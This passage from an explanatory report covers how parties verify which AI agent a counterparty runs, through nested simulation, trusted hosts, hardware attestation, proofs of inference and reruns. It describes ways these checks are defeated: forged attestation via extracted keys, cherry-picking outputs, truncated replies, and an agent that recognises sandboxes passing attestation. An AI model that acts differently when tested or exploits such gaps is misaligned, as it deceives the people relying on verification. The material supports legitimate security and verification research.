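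Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner separately tested how well models read programs. They showed models 239 programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time without comments and class names, and 84% when every name was scrambled. The researchers got the correct answers by running the programs, which is usually more reliable than reading them for such a narrow question.

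In another test, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs, even if the text was not identical. Each of ten matches paired two independently written programs. They cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. This approach is much less brittle than MIRROR, but the opponents had the same instructions, so the test didn't show whether a hostile program could fake the similarity.

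The experiments are small, with two players and simple games, and use models from 2025. They also assume that each side sees the opponent's real code, which was true because the experimenters ran everything.

### Simulating both agents together

In Kovarik and colleagues' 2024 paper on joint simulation, the host has a larger role. Before the real game, it tries to simulate the same two programs in the same situation. Inside that simulation, it tries to run another, and so on. Each attempt has a 1% chance of being refused, so the chain ends after 99 simulations on average. The innermost pair of programs acts first. Each pair further out sees the results of all the simulations inside its own before acting, and only the outermost pair's actions count.

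A single simulation would not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because programs that had just observed it could infer that they were in the real game and would defect. With nested simulations, a program that has observed 40 can't determine whether it is in the real game or the 41st simulation.

Suppose both programs cooperate unless they have seen the other defect, and defect from then on. With Howard's payoffs, a program that considers defecting faces two possibilities:

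- With probability 1%, it is in the real game, and its owner gets 3 instead of 2.
- With probability 99%, it is in a simulation. The pairs further out will see the defection and defect too, so its owner gets 1 instead of 2.

On average, defecting lowers the program's payoff by 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so the program cooperates. With these payoffs, it cooperates as long as the device simulates at least half the time.

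Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to playing the game repeatedly without a known end. It therefore also allows unfair outcomes, such as one program defecting unpunished whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. If the device has a known maximum depth, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma breaks down. A program that sees the maximum number of simulations must be in the real game, so it defects. The pair of programs one level below then gains nothing by cooperating, and the same reasoning applies at every lower level.

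Their example of such a host is a trusted third party called Cecile. Alice and Bob are each willing to give a lot to a charity only if the other does, so each authorises her to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf. They send her programs that read the list of numbers produced by the nested simulations and return an amount. Cecile runs the procedure and donates the amounts that the outermost programs return.

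Alice and Bob don't have to prove that their simulated and deployed programs match, because Cecile uses the same files for both. But they have to trust her to run those files unaltered, draw the refusals fairly and donate the right amounts. Her computer must also have no flaw that lets a program find out whether it is in the real run. Kovarik and colleagues are confident that this is achievable when the programs see only a list of numbers. If the agents made the donations through their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems for the simulation. Kovarik and colleagues also suggest that cryptography might let the players run the simulation jointly without her.

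### Hosts with interests of their own

Cecile could make money by breaking these rules. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a program that could distinguish the real game from a simulation could cooperate in every simulation and then defect in the real game, earning its owner 3 instead of 2. The owner would pay Cecile up to 1 for information that identifies the real game.

In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023), Sun, Stephenson and colleagues object that research on cooperation between AI agents often assumes an honest host. A real host sees everyone's plans and can act on them. Suppose the two highest bids in an auction are 100 and 60, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. An auctioneer who sees both bids can add a false bid of 99, so the winner pays 99 instead of 60. On blockchains, whoever decides the order of transactions can similarly see a large trade coming,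 simulate its effect on the price, and insert their own trades just before and after it.

Hosts can also take bribes. Sun and colleagues describe two drivers at a junction who obey random signals from a mediator. Each expects a payoff of about 4.3, but a driver who always goes first earns 7. That driver could pay the mediator 2 each time and still keep 5. The other driver could not prove the bribe from a single signal, because an honest mediator would sometimes have sent the same one.

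A host that only certifies which program an owner is running poses a similar danger. Sun and colleagues point out that the host could take bribes to misreport an agent's parameters with little risk, because no single agent would have evidence of the fraud. They expect that agents might then stop relying on hosts and go back to predicting each other from past behaviour, losing some of the gains from cooperation.

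Several members of the team worked for blockchain organisations, and the team proposes using cryptography to spread the host's job over many computers. But much of its evidence that hosts exploit what they see comes from blockchains. Having many computers repeat the program protects its result, but doesn't by itself keep the inputs secret or put them in a fair order. Hash commitments help with secrecy, since the host learns nothing useful until every program is in. If both owners also contribute to the random draw, either can repeat the run afterwards to check the host's reported result, though this wouldn't reveal whether the host had secretly passed on one side's code.

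### Preventing a deviation or punishing it

Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways to keep a party to its commitment. The system can make deviation impossible, for example with cryptographic proofs that the right program ran, or it can monitor for deviation and punish it. When they wrote, most working systems relied on punishment because proofs took a lot of computation. Even for a network as small as GPT-2, a proof made each run 10 to 20 times slower.

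The fine has to be larger if cheating is discovered after the deal than if it is discovered before. Suppose someone discovers Bobble's substitution with probability d after Bobble has taken the money, and fines it F. Cheating earns Bobble 150 − dF and honesty earns 25, so the fine has to be at least 125/d to deter cheating. With a 50% chance of discovery, that is 250. A fine of 100 was enough when the same check took place before the deal and let Alice withdraw.

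No fixed fine works if the possible gain has no clear limit. Suppose discovery is certain and Bobble has put down a deposit of 250. This deters it from stealing 150 from Alice, but if another client brings an account of 10,000, Bobble gains 9,750 by stealing it and losing the deposit. It can serve small clients honestly for years while it waits for such an account. Sun and colleagues call payoffs *fat-tail* when rare opportunities are worth many times the usual amount. A deposit large enough to deter theft in even the rarest case would tie up far more money than an ordinary deal is worth.

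Their example is an attack on Ethereum in April 2023. Ethereum's validators take turns adding blocks of transactions, and each puts up a deposit that it can lose for misconduct. Many use blocks that others have assembled. According to Flashbots' *Post mortem* (2023), the validator commits to a block by signing for it unseen, and a trusted relay then reveals the contents. A flaw in the relay's software let one validator see the contents without being bound by its signature. The validator used them to take about $20 million from trading bots that were trying to profit from other people's orders.

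Someone described the theft in public within seven hours, and an analyst had fully reconstructed it about two hours later. Unchained (2023) reported that the network penalised the validator. But Blockworks' *Ethereum Validator Goes Rogue, Frontruns MEV Bots for $25M* (2023) explains that the usual penalty is only part of the deposit, while both outlets put the gain at $25 million.

The relay was supposed to prevent this kind of deviation, so the case also shows that a preventive system depends on its software working correctly. Flashbots responded by improving prevention rather than increasing fines. Relays now reveal a block's contents to the validator only after publishing the block. To block a related attack, they also introduced a time limit after which they reveal nothing. The first limit, two seconds, made some honest validators miss their turn, so the relays raised it to three. A relay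 cannot distinguish an honest validator with a slow connection from a dishonest one that is waiting on purpose, so any limit strict enough to stop dishonest validators will sometimes shut out honest ones.

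## Can hardware attest which program is running?

A supplier may insist on running its agent on its own servers instead of handing it to a host. The buyer then needs evidence about a machine it cannot inspect, owned by the supplier it suspects. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model, so an identity credential is not enough.

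Software that checks itself doesn't protect against a dishonest owner either. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a monitor that compares an agent's model, tools and prompt hash with approved versions before a run, and blocks the run if anything differs. This protects an organisation from tampering with its agents. But a dishonest supplier can rewrite the monitor, because it runs on the supplier's own machine.

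The supplier cannot alter the processor as easily as its software. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's operator. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while newer designs, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The operator can still switch the machine off, but the operator's software should not be able to read or alter what is protected. In *remote attestation*, the hardware signs a statement of which program was loaded, and someone elsewhere can check it.

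### The check, step by step

1. As the program loads, the processor computes a hash of it, called the *measurement*.
2. The buyer sends a fresh random number, called a *nonce*.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the nonce together, using a key that the supplier's software cannot read.
4. The buyer checks the signature, and then the certificate in which the processor's maker confirms that the key belongs to one of its genuine processors.
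5. The buyer checks that the nonce is the one it sent and that the measurement is the one it expected.

Without the signature, the supplier could type in the expected measurement, and without the certificate, it could sign the report with a key it had made up. The buyer's nonce prevents replay, in which the supplier records a genuine report about a fair agent and sends it again after loading a harsher one.

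The buyer can also pay a specialist service to do the checking. The buyer should still create the nonce itself or look for it in the service's result. Draft guidance from the IETF (2026), the body that sets internet standards, allows both options.

A server starts in stages, and each stage measures the next before starting it. In an example from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues' *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, permanent code in the machine measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the core of the operating system, and that core could go on to measure an application. No stage measures itself, because an altered stage could give a false hash. A common way to combine the results is to start from a fixed value m₀ and update it with each component cᵢ:

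mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁, H(cᵢ)),

where H is the hash function. The final value depends on every component and on their order, so replacing the operating system changes it even if the bargaining program stays the same.

### One agent's parts

Suppose the supplier's agent consists of a bargaining program, a prompt, and a language model with 140 gigabytes of weights. The supplier runs the agent in a protected virtual machine, and the buyer has already simulated a copy.

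The measurement covers the code that is in the virtual machine when it starts. It doesn't automatically cover files that the code later reads from a disk, which usually include the weights. The supplier can write the hash of the weights into the bargaining program, which then hashes the file as it reads it and stops if the two hashes differ. The buyer knows that this comparison takes place because the measurement covers the code that makes it. At one gigabyte a second, hashing the weights takes a little over two minutes at each start.

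The measured program can include the prompt and settings, or it can check their hashes in the same way. For stored memory, the measurement can show only the starting state, such as an empty memory, not what the agent has learned since.

The model usually runs on a separate graphics accelerator, outside the processor's protected area. NVIDIA has offered a protected mode for its accelerators since the generation that includes the H100. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) examines how this mode works. It requires a protected virtual machine on the main processor. The operator could tap the hardware link between the virtual machine and the accelerator, so the two first agree on a shared secret and derive from it the keys that protect their traffic. The accelerator also signs a report about its own state, using an identity key fixed during manufacture.

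The buyer therefore has two reports to check, one from the processor and one from the accelerator. If asked for a combined check, Intel's attestation service verifies the processor's report itself and forwards the accelerator's report to NVIDIA. The buyer must also know that both reports come from the same machine, since a supplier could otherwise send a genuine report from an accelerator the agent doesn't use.

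Outsiders can verify only part of this protection. Gu and colleagues note that most of the relevant NVIDIA software is closed, and they had to infer much of the design from patents and from messages between components. An NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents differ on which internal processor handles attestation. The server Gu and colleagues tested had eight accelerators, but its protected mode did not support using several together, which would have been a serious limit for a large model.

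### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid report shows that a genuine processor loaded a program with a certain measurement. To check that this is the program it simulated, the buyer has to compute the expected measurement from its own copy. If the supplier gave the buyer source code, this requires a reproducible build. A buyer who accepts the expected value from the supplier learns only that the supplier is running whatever the supplier chose to measure. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes this point about agents with secret code, which can prove that some program ran correctly but not that the program has any property the other side cares about.

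Attestation also doesn't show that the program is fair or free of faults. *AI Identity* (2026) observes that a trusted execution environment faithfully executes whatever code it is given. An agent that recognises sandboxes would therefore pass every attestation check.

The measurement describes the program at startup, but a program can load new instructions later. The buyer therefore has to search the measured code for anything that downloads an update or runs text as code. This search is not enough for a language-model agent, because ordinary text, such as an outside tool's description, can work as an instruction. Some researchers therefore want to attest behaviour as well. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes AEGIS, a system that attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from the job it was authorised to do. The buyer would learn whether the agent kept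 to those limits, but not whether it was the agent the buyer had simulated.

The supplier also controls the network connection, so the agent's inputs may be false. A supplier could send its agent an invented market price to make it bargain harder. The agent's program can guard against this by checking the price server's certificate, but this works only if that server reports true prices.

Wolf and colleagues note that hardware attestation does not by itself stop someone from altering a result after the program has produced it. To address this, the program usually adds a hash of its input and output to the data that the processor signs. If the supplier then changes an offer of 50 to 65, the hash no longer matches.

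The supplier could still choose among genuine offers. Suppose the agent makes a hard offer with probability 0.4 and otherwise offers an even split. If the supplier starts five identical copies, the chance that at least one makes the hard offer is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The supplier can then forward that offer and discard the others. All five copies have the right measurement, and each can answer the buyer's nonce. To prevent this, the buyer can contribute to the random seed, so that every copy makes the same offer. The program must then give the same output whenever it receives the same seed and inputs, which can be difficult on graphics accelerators.

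Finally, the buyer has to trust the processor's maker and whoever controls the premises. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, sets out both assumptions. In a cloud data centre, the same company usually owns the building and runs the software that manages the virtual machines. AMD's design protects against that company's software but relies on the company not to attack the hardware physically.

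### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, is the best-known system that lets outsiders check server software in this way. It handles requests that are too demanding for the models on an iPhone or a Mac. Apple designed it to keep users' data private, but it also has to solve the buyer's problem, because researchers who inspect the software need to know that the servers run the same software.

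Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a user's device makes this check automatically before it sends a request. Apple records the measurements of each software release in a public append-only log. The device compares the attested measurements of the available servers with the log, then encrypts the request so that only servers whose software is in the log can decrypt it. Servers can run only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can add more while they are running. This closes one of the gaps above, but only for code.

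Apple also publishes the software itself, which outsiders can compare with the log. It promises to do so within 90 days of logging a release or when the relevant software update becomes available, whichever is sooner. A device may therefore trust a release that no outsider has yet examined. Apple could not later publish a different program under the logged measurement, but outsiders might discover a problem only after users had sent their data.

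According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can download each release and run it in a virtual machine on a Mac. This is close to what a buyer would want to do with a supplier's agent. However, the included language models are for demonstration, so researchers can study how the software handles data but can't use those models to predict how Apple's production model will answer a particular request.

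The security company Trail of Bits was otherwise positive about the design, but its *PCC* (2024) objected that the guarantees to users are limited because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple designed the processors, wrote the software and ran the servers. A buyer would be in the same position if the supplier also made the chip that attested its agent. The public log makes some kinds of cheating easier to detect, but it can't show that Apple's hardware reports its measurements correctly.

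To guard against attacks on the machines themselves, Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution before sealing it, fits a switch that detects tampering, and has an outside observer monitor checks at the data centre. It also hides users' identities from the system that distributes requests, so that someone who has compromised one server cannot direct a chosen person's data to it. Hiding identities would be hard in a negotiation, where the supplier normally knows who the buyer is.

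In 2026, Apple began to extend the system to Google's data centres, using Intel processors, NVIDIA accelerators and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that hardware from at least two independent makers attests any component that could leak user data if compromised. Apple also keeps an append-only record of every machine in the Google part of the system. The arrangement partly answers the objection about keys, because Apple no longer makes all the hardware that attests its software. However, Apple still approves all the software. It planned to phase in the full protections during a preview over the summer.

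### The cost of attesting an agent

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and answer messages. The researchers ran OpenClaw in a protected environment on Amazon's cloud. They wanted to let a developer prove that a particular *guardrail*, a program that screens an agent's inputs and answers, had run before a user received a reply.

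The protected environment first loads and measures a public program containing the guardrail. This program then loads the developer's private agent and passes all its messages through the guardrail. For each reply, the signed document contains the measurement of the public program and a hash of the user's message and the reply. The researchers simulated three kinds of cheating, and the check caught every attempt: 10 that changed a line of guardrail code, 100 that changed a byte in the signed document, and 100 that changed a reply.

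These are the average times, in seconds:

| Step | Ordinary server | Protected environment | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety guardrail | 0.42 | 0.55 | 30% |
| Agent's reply to the same messages | 2.05 | 2.83 | 38% |
| Fact-checking guardrail | 15.96 | 20.41 | 28% |
| Agent's reply to the same messages | 1.93 | 2.41 | 25% |
| Producing the signed document | – | 0.10 | – |
| Checking it | – | 0.005 | – |

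Attestation takes about a tenth of a second, and most of the delay comes from encryption and from routing network traffic into and out of the protected environment. Either delay would hardly matter in a negotiation. The hardware cost rose much more, from $0.0104 to $0.192 an hour (about $7.50 to $140 a month), because the whole protected system has to fit in memory. A supplier bargaining over large contracts could easily afford this, but a hobbyist might not.

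The measurement doesn't cover the agent, since the public program loads it later as secret data. The agent's language model, GPT-5.1, ran outside the protected environment. The measured program called it over the internet, so users had to trust the company that ran the model. Jin and colleagues acknowledge these limits and warn against presenting their proof as a proof of safety. One of their guardrails recognised only 54% of unsafe messages, and a developer can study a public guardrail to find ways around it.

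The design would be better suited to a simple cap on the agent's demands. The buyer could read the short program that enforces the cap, and attestation would show that this program had approved each offer. The agent must not be able to run commands inside the protected environment, because it might then be able to switch off the cap. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only prompts and similar text, not executable code.

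### The failures of 2025

Attestation depends on the processor keeping its signing key secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a current server could obtain such keys. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for attacks of this type.

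Different guarantees failed for each maker:

- **Intel.** The researchers extracted a key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They could then sign false reports for both SGX and TDX, with any measurement they liked, for programs that had no protection at all.
- **AMD.** They extracted secret keys from a program inside a virtual machine protected by the newest version of SEV-SNP. This broke the promise to keep a program's data secret from the machine's operator.
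- **NVIDIA.** They passed the accelerator check while running their programs without protection, and could present another computer's accelerator report as their own. They did this by way of the broken Intel attestation, on which the accelerator's protection relied.

The Intel failure is the most damaging for a buyer, because a supplier with such a key could run a harsh agent and send a valid report about the fair one. The researchers also tested real services, including BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions and relies on TDX to keep its operators honest. They showed that a dishonest operator could trade ahead of users without being detected.

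In its response, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirmed that the research extended earlier attacks to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6, but maintained that its products were never meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations.

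The replies are consistent with what both companies had published before. *AMD SEV-SNP* therefore treats the attacks as confirmation that users must trust whoever hosts the hardware. But as Chuang and colleagues point out, many services had adopted the technology to avoid trusting the operator. Some let anyone join with a machine at home if it passed attestation. For those services, the attacks that the makers exclude can be carried out by the operators whom attestation was supposed to guard against.

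### What has changed since

Intel told the researchers that it cannot fix the hardware weakness in existing processors with an update, and Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. The main response has been to verify a machine's location or owner as well as what it runs.

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes Intel's scheme, in which the owner of a machine signs a statement linking the machine's unique identifier to the owner's name. A buyer can then check that an attested agent runs on hardware belonging to, for example, a particular cloud company.

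*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a similar scheme that works with processors from several makers. An organisation, such as a cloud company, issues a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it manages, and the buyer compares this identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. A supplier who has extracted the key from a processor in its own office can forge a report, but the maker's certificate links the stolen key to that processor, so the report doesn't match any certificate the organisation issued. In Sakurai's tests, the comparison added about five milliseconds. The scheme assumes that the attacker cannot reach the organisation's machines, so the buyer has to trust the organisation's physical security.

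The Proof of Cloud Alliance divides that trust among several organisations. They keep a joint public record of where each processor is, and add a machine only after a majority vote. Registration can require members to visit the machine in person. This is slower and more expensive than a certificate from a single company, but the buyer doesn't have to rely on any one organisation.

Knowing that a server is in a guarded building is less reassuring if it uses AMD's EPYC Milan processors, an older generation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting a root secret behind these processors' attestation keys using software alone, so an attacker who controls a server's software may not need to touch the hardware. A buyer can refuse reports from these processors.

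### When the suspected cheat owns the machine

Bobble earns $25,000 by being honest and $150,000 by stealing Alice's savings. Suppose Alice relies on an attestation report from a server in Bobble's own office. The equipment for forging the report would have cost $170,000 by the older estimate, more than Bobble could steal from her. If the equipment costs $1,000, Bobble makes $149,000 before paying for the skilled work. That work would have to cost more than $124,000 to make honesty the better choice. Bobble can also use the same key to deceive other clients until someone discovers the fraud and the maker revokes the key.

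Alice cannot assume that attestation has a fixed detection rate either, because it catches nearly every cheating supplier who cannot forge a report and none who can. If she suspects that half of all suppliers cheat, she needs a check that catches three cheats in four, so attestation is adequate only if at most one cheat in four can forge reports. Alice has no obvious way to estimate that share, and the suppliers who can forge reports have the most reason to offer attestation.

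Attestation from Bobble's own server still has some value. It would reveal that a technician had loaded the wrong version or that an intruder had changed the agent over the internet, since neither would normally be able to forge a report. And if Bobble itself were caught forging a signature, it could hardly call that an accident, as it might if it had only loaded the wrong file.

To guard against Bobble itself, Alice should insist that the assistant run on a machine that Bobble can't physically reach, for example at a cloud company with no stake in the deal. She should also require proof that the attested processor belongs to that company, because Bobble could otherwise rent a cloud server but run the assistant on a machine in its office. She then has to trust the processor's maker, and trust the cloud company not to attack its own hardware or let Bobble do so. She doesn't have to trust the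 cloud company's software or its ordinary administrators, as she would if she relied entirely on a host.

This arrangement fails if Bobble is the cloud company, because even a genuine ownership certificate would name the party Alice suspects. She would have to ask for the assistant to run in a competitor's data centre or on her own machine. If it ran on her machine, Bobble would have to worry that she might use the same kind of attack to read its assistant's secrets.

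## Can an agent's outputs show which model produced them?

Attestation from Bobble's own server is weak evidence because Bobble can tamper with the hardware that signs it. Evidence from the agent's answers would not depend on who owns the machine. The supplier can attach a mathematical proof of which model produced an answer, an auditor who has the model can rerun a sample of answers, or the buyer can compare many answers with those of a known model. A proof is the strongest evidence and a comparison is the weakest, but a comparison needs no cooperation from the supplier.

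### Proving an answer

Let w be a language model's weights, x the text it receives and y its answer. The supplier wants to convince the buyer that y = f(w, x), where f is the model's computation, without revealing w. Publishing a hash of the weights isn't enough, because the buyer could check it only by seeing them. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing beyond its truth. For a model's answer, it works as follows:

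1. The supplier publishes a commitment to w.
2. The buyer sends x.
3. The supplier runs the model, keeps every intermediate value and returns y.
4. The supplier computes a proof that each value follows from the committed weights, x and the values before it, and that the last step gives y.
5. The buyer checks the proof against the commitment, x and y, without running the model.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the techniques that make step 5 so much cheaper than running the model. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, and each entry of the result is a long sum. A method called *sumcheck* lets the buyer check such a sum without adding it up. Suppose the supplier claims that these four committed numbers add up to 17:

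| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 5 |
| **Bottom** | 2 | 7 |

The supplier reports row totals of 8 and 9, which do add up to 17. The buyer then picks a random number, say 10, and the supplier merges the rows by adding 10 times the difference between them to the top row. This gives 3 + 10 × (2 − 3) = −7 and 5 + 10 × (7 − 5) = 25. The buyer can work out from the row totals alone that the merged row should total 8 + 10 × (9 − 8) = 18. They merge the two remaining numbers into one in the same way, and the buyer checks that number against the commitment. (This takes a special kind of commitment, since an ordinary hash of the file doesn't allow such a check.)

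If the supplier had claimed a total of 18, it would have had to misreport a row, for example as 10 instead of 9. The merged row would then have to total 28, but it really totals 18. The supplier would have to keep lying until the last number, which would not match the commitment. The lie would go unnoticed in this round only if the buyer picked 0, and real systems pick from so many numbers that the chance of this is negligible. Each round halves the table, so 30 rounds are enough for a billion numbers.

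For steps that are not sums, such as taking exponentials, the supplier proves that each input-output pair appears in a table both sides have agreed on. In practice, a hash of the supplier's earlier messages replaces the buyer's random picks, so the supplier can produce the whole proof alone and anyone can check it later.

The supplier can also prove each layer of the network separately, as in *NanoZK* (2026), so that many machines can work on the proof of one answer at once. It publishes a hash of the values that each layer passes to the next, and the hashes show that each layer started from the values the previous one produced.

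A valid proof doesn't show which machine did the work or whether the supplier also ran other models. A buyer who acts only on answers with valid proofs doesn't need to know either.

### Fixing the random choices

Language models usually choose each *token*, or word fragment, partly at random. As with attested offers, a supplier could therefore run the committed model many times and prove only the answer it liked best. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) prevents this by proving y = f(w, x, r), where r is a random seed that the program derives from a number the client sends.

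Suppose the model gives an even split a probability of 0.6 and a hard offer 0.4. The program turns the seed into a number between 0 and 1 and chooses the even split if that number is below 0.6. If the number is 0.73, the program chooses the hard offer, and that is the only output the supplier can prove.

In a negotiation, the buyer should not choose the seed alone either, because a buyer with a copy of the model could try thousands of seeds beforehand and send one that produces a generous offer. The two sides can avoid this by each committing to a number and then adding the numbers together, as in the shared draw that Kalai and colleagues describe.

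### How fast are the proofs?

The overhead of 10 to 20 times that Sun and colleagues cited in 2023 was for small networks on ordinary processors. Researchers have since moved to much larger models. On November 2, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a research prototype that is the most prominent recent system. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, the model whose leaderboard variant differed from the public release.

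These are the speeds that developers have reported, several of them collected by Xia and colleagues:

| System | Model and number of parameters | Hardware | Tokens proved per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion | One A100 accelerator | 2.6 |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | Server without accelerators | 1.4 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 accelerator | 53 |
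| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 accelerator | 44 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One H100 accelerator | 110 |

The systems differ in their security levels and in how much text they prove at once, so the table does not rank them. FlashProve also benefits from the design of Maverick, which uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. Attestable's figure comes from the company itself, which has not published its code.

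Producing the proofs still takes far more computation than running the model. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve needs about 72 times as much accelerator time as ordinary use of the model, and about 94 times under the heaviest load tested. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable, but compares it with a specially written program that runs the same integer arithmetic.

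But proving each answer costs little. Solberg estimates 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens at public prices. In the trust game, Alice could spend thousands of dollars on checking a match and still profit. The delay may matter more. Sable takes a minute and a half for a request of that length. FlashProve reaches its speed by proving 24 requests together, and each batch takes nearly four minutes. These delays are acceptable for a supply contract but far too long for agents that trade in milliseconds.

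Checking a proof is easier than producing one. A FlashProve proof for 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. The supplier first commits to the weights, which takes 39 minutes, and that commitment covers about 16 million requests.

The buyer also has to trust the program that checks the proof, since a faulty checker might accept a false proof. FlashProve's developers wrote a slow version in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and proved that it accepts only statements covered by their security theorem. A faster version gave the same result on every test proof. But Help Net Security reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code describe exactly the same system.

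### The proof covers an integer version of the model

Models normally run on floating-point numbers, and small rounding differences can change their results from one run to the next. A proof needs a computation with exactly one correct result, so Sable and FlashProve convert the model to integer arithmetic and prove that version instead.

This conversion changes the agent's policy but may leave the agent about as capable as before. Solberg found that the integer and original versions of Qwen2.5 had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard set of texts. The integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

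FlashProve's integer model differed from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If these differences were independent, even the lower rate would leave only about one 100-token reply in 1,100 without any. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point runs matched the integer model's first choice throughout. Even an honest provider could not have proved those replies under the strict rule. The supplier therefore has to deploy the integer version, and the buyer has to simulate the same version.

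Sable proves the entire reply, including the random choices and the point at which the model stops, but it isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so he recommends the current version of Sable only for models with public weights.

FlashProve hides the model's weights but not its architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists further limits from Anthropic's technical report: FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, assumes that the model always picks its most likely token, and might leak information about the weights through how long a proof takes. By default, each proof covers only one token. Solberg points out that even when FlashProve checks a whole stored reply, a truncated reply passes as a complete, shorter one. A supplier could therefore cut off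 a concession at the end of its agent's message and still pass the check.

### Proving only part of the computation

Proving a random sample of the computation takes less computing than proving all of it, and can also work with the floating-point model that actually runs. In *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the provider runs its model as usual and records the intermediate values. It then commits to the record and proves randomly selected pieces of it, allowing for rounding in each one.

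This works against a provider who saves money by using a cheaper model throughout a response, because nearly every piece would be wrong. But at the default setting of 315 pieces, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response without failing the check. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 2,073 pieces and about 6.6 times as much proving work. In an offer of 100 tokens, changing the price from 50 to 65 might alter a single token, or 1%. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the system's guarantee.

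Sampling parts of the network has the same weakness. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves the computation of randomly selected layers and reports one trial on a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters. If a proof covers 8 of 80 layers, a supplier who alters one layer has a 90% chance of escaping detection.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that needs even less computation and reveals only the values and weights along a path through the network. Committing to all the values took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove a full run of a model with 7 billion parameters. Because the buyer sees some of the weights, the method gives up some secrecy as well as certainty.

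### Rerunning some of the answers

An auditor who has the weights can check an answer by running the model again on the same input, including any hidden prompt. A supplier with a secret model would therefore have to trust the auditor with it. Checking an existing answer is faster than generating it, because the model can process all its tokens in parallel. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup at three to five times.

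Matching outputs to a model is difficult because the same model can give different results when run twice on the same input. Computers store floating-point numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

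In a language model, this order can depend on the type of accelerator, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. The resulting differences are usually too small to matter. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may change too.

A model can produce different outputs from the same input even at a temperature of zero, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one Qwen model on the same input, with the same software and at temperature zero, produced 80 different outputs.

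Some researchers try to eliminate the differences. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that makes every honest rerun bit-for-bit identical, so an auditor can settle a dispute by comparing two files. However, any remaining variation would make an honest operator look dishonest. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that checks new tokens before releasing them by recomputing them in a fixed order of arithmetic, and goes back if the results differ. Exact comparison generally requires both sides to use the same hardware and software, but a supplier and an outside auditor may use different setups.

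Karvonen and colleagues instead measure how far an answer departs from the expected one. The provider and the auditor share a random seed, from which both compute the same random number gᵢ for each possible token i. The model gives that token a score ℓᵢ, and at temperature T it should pick the token with the highest total

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ.

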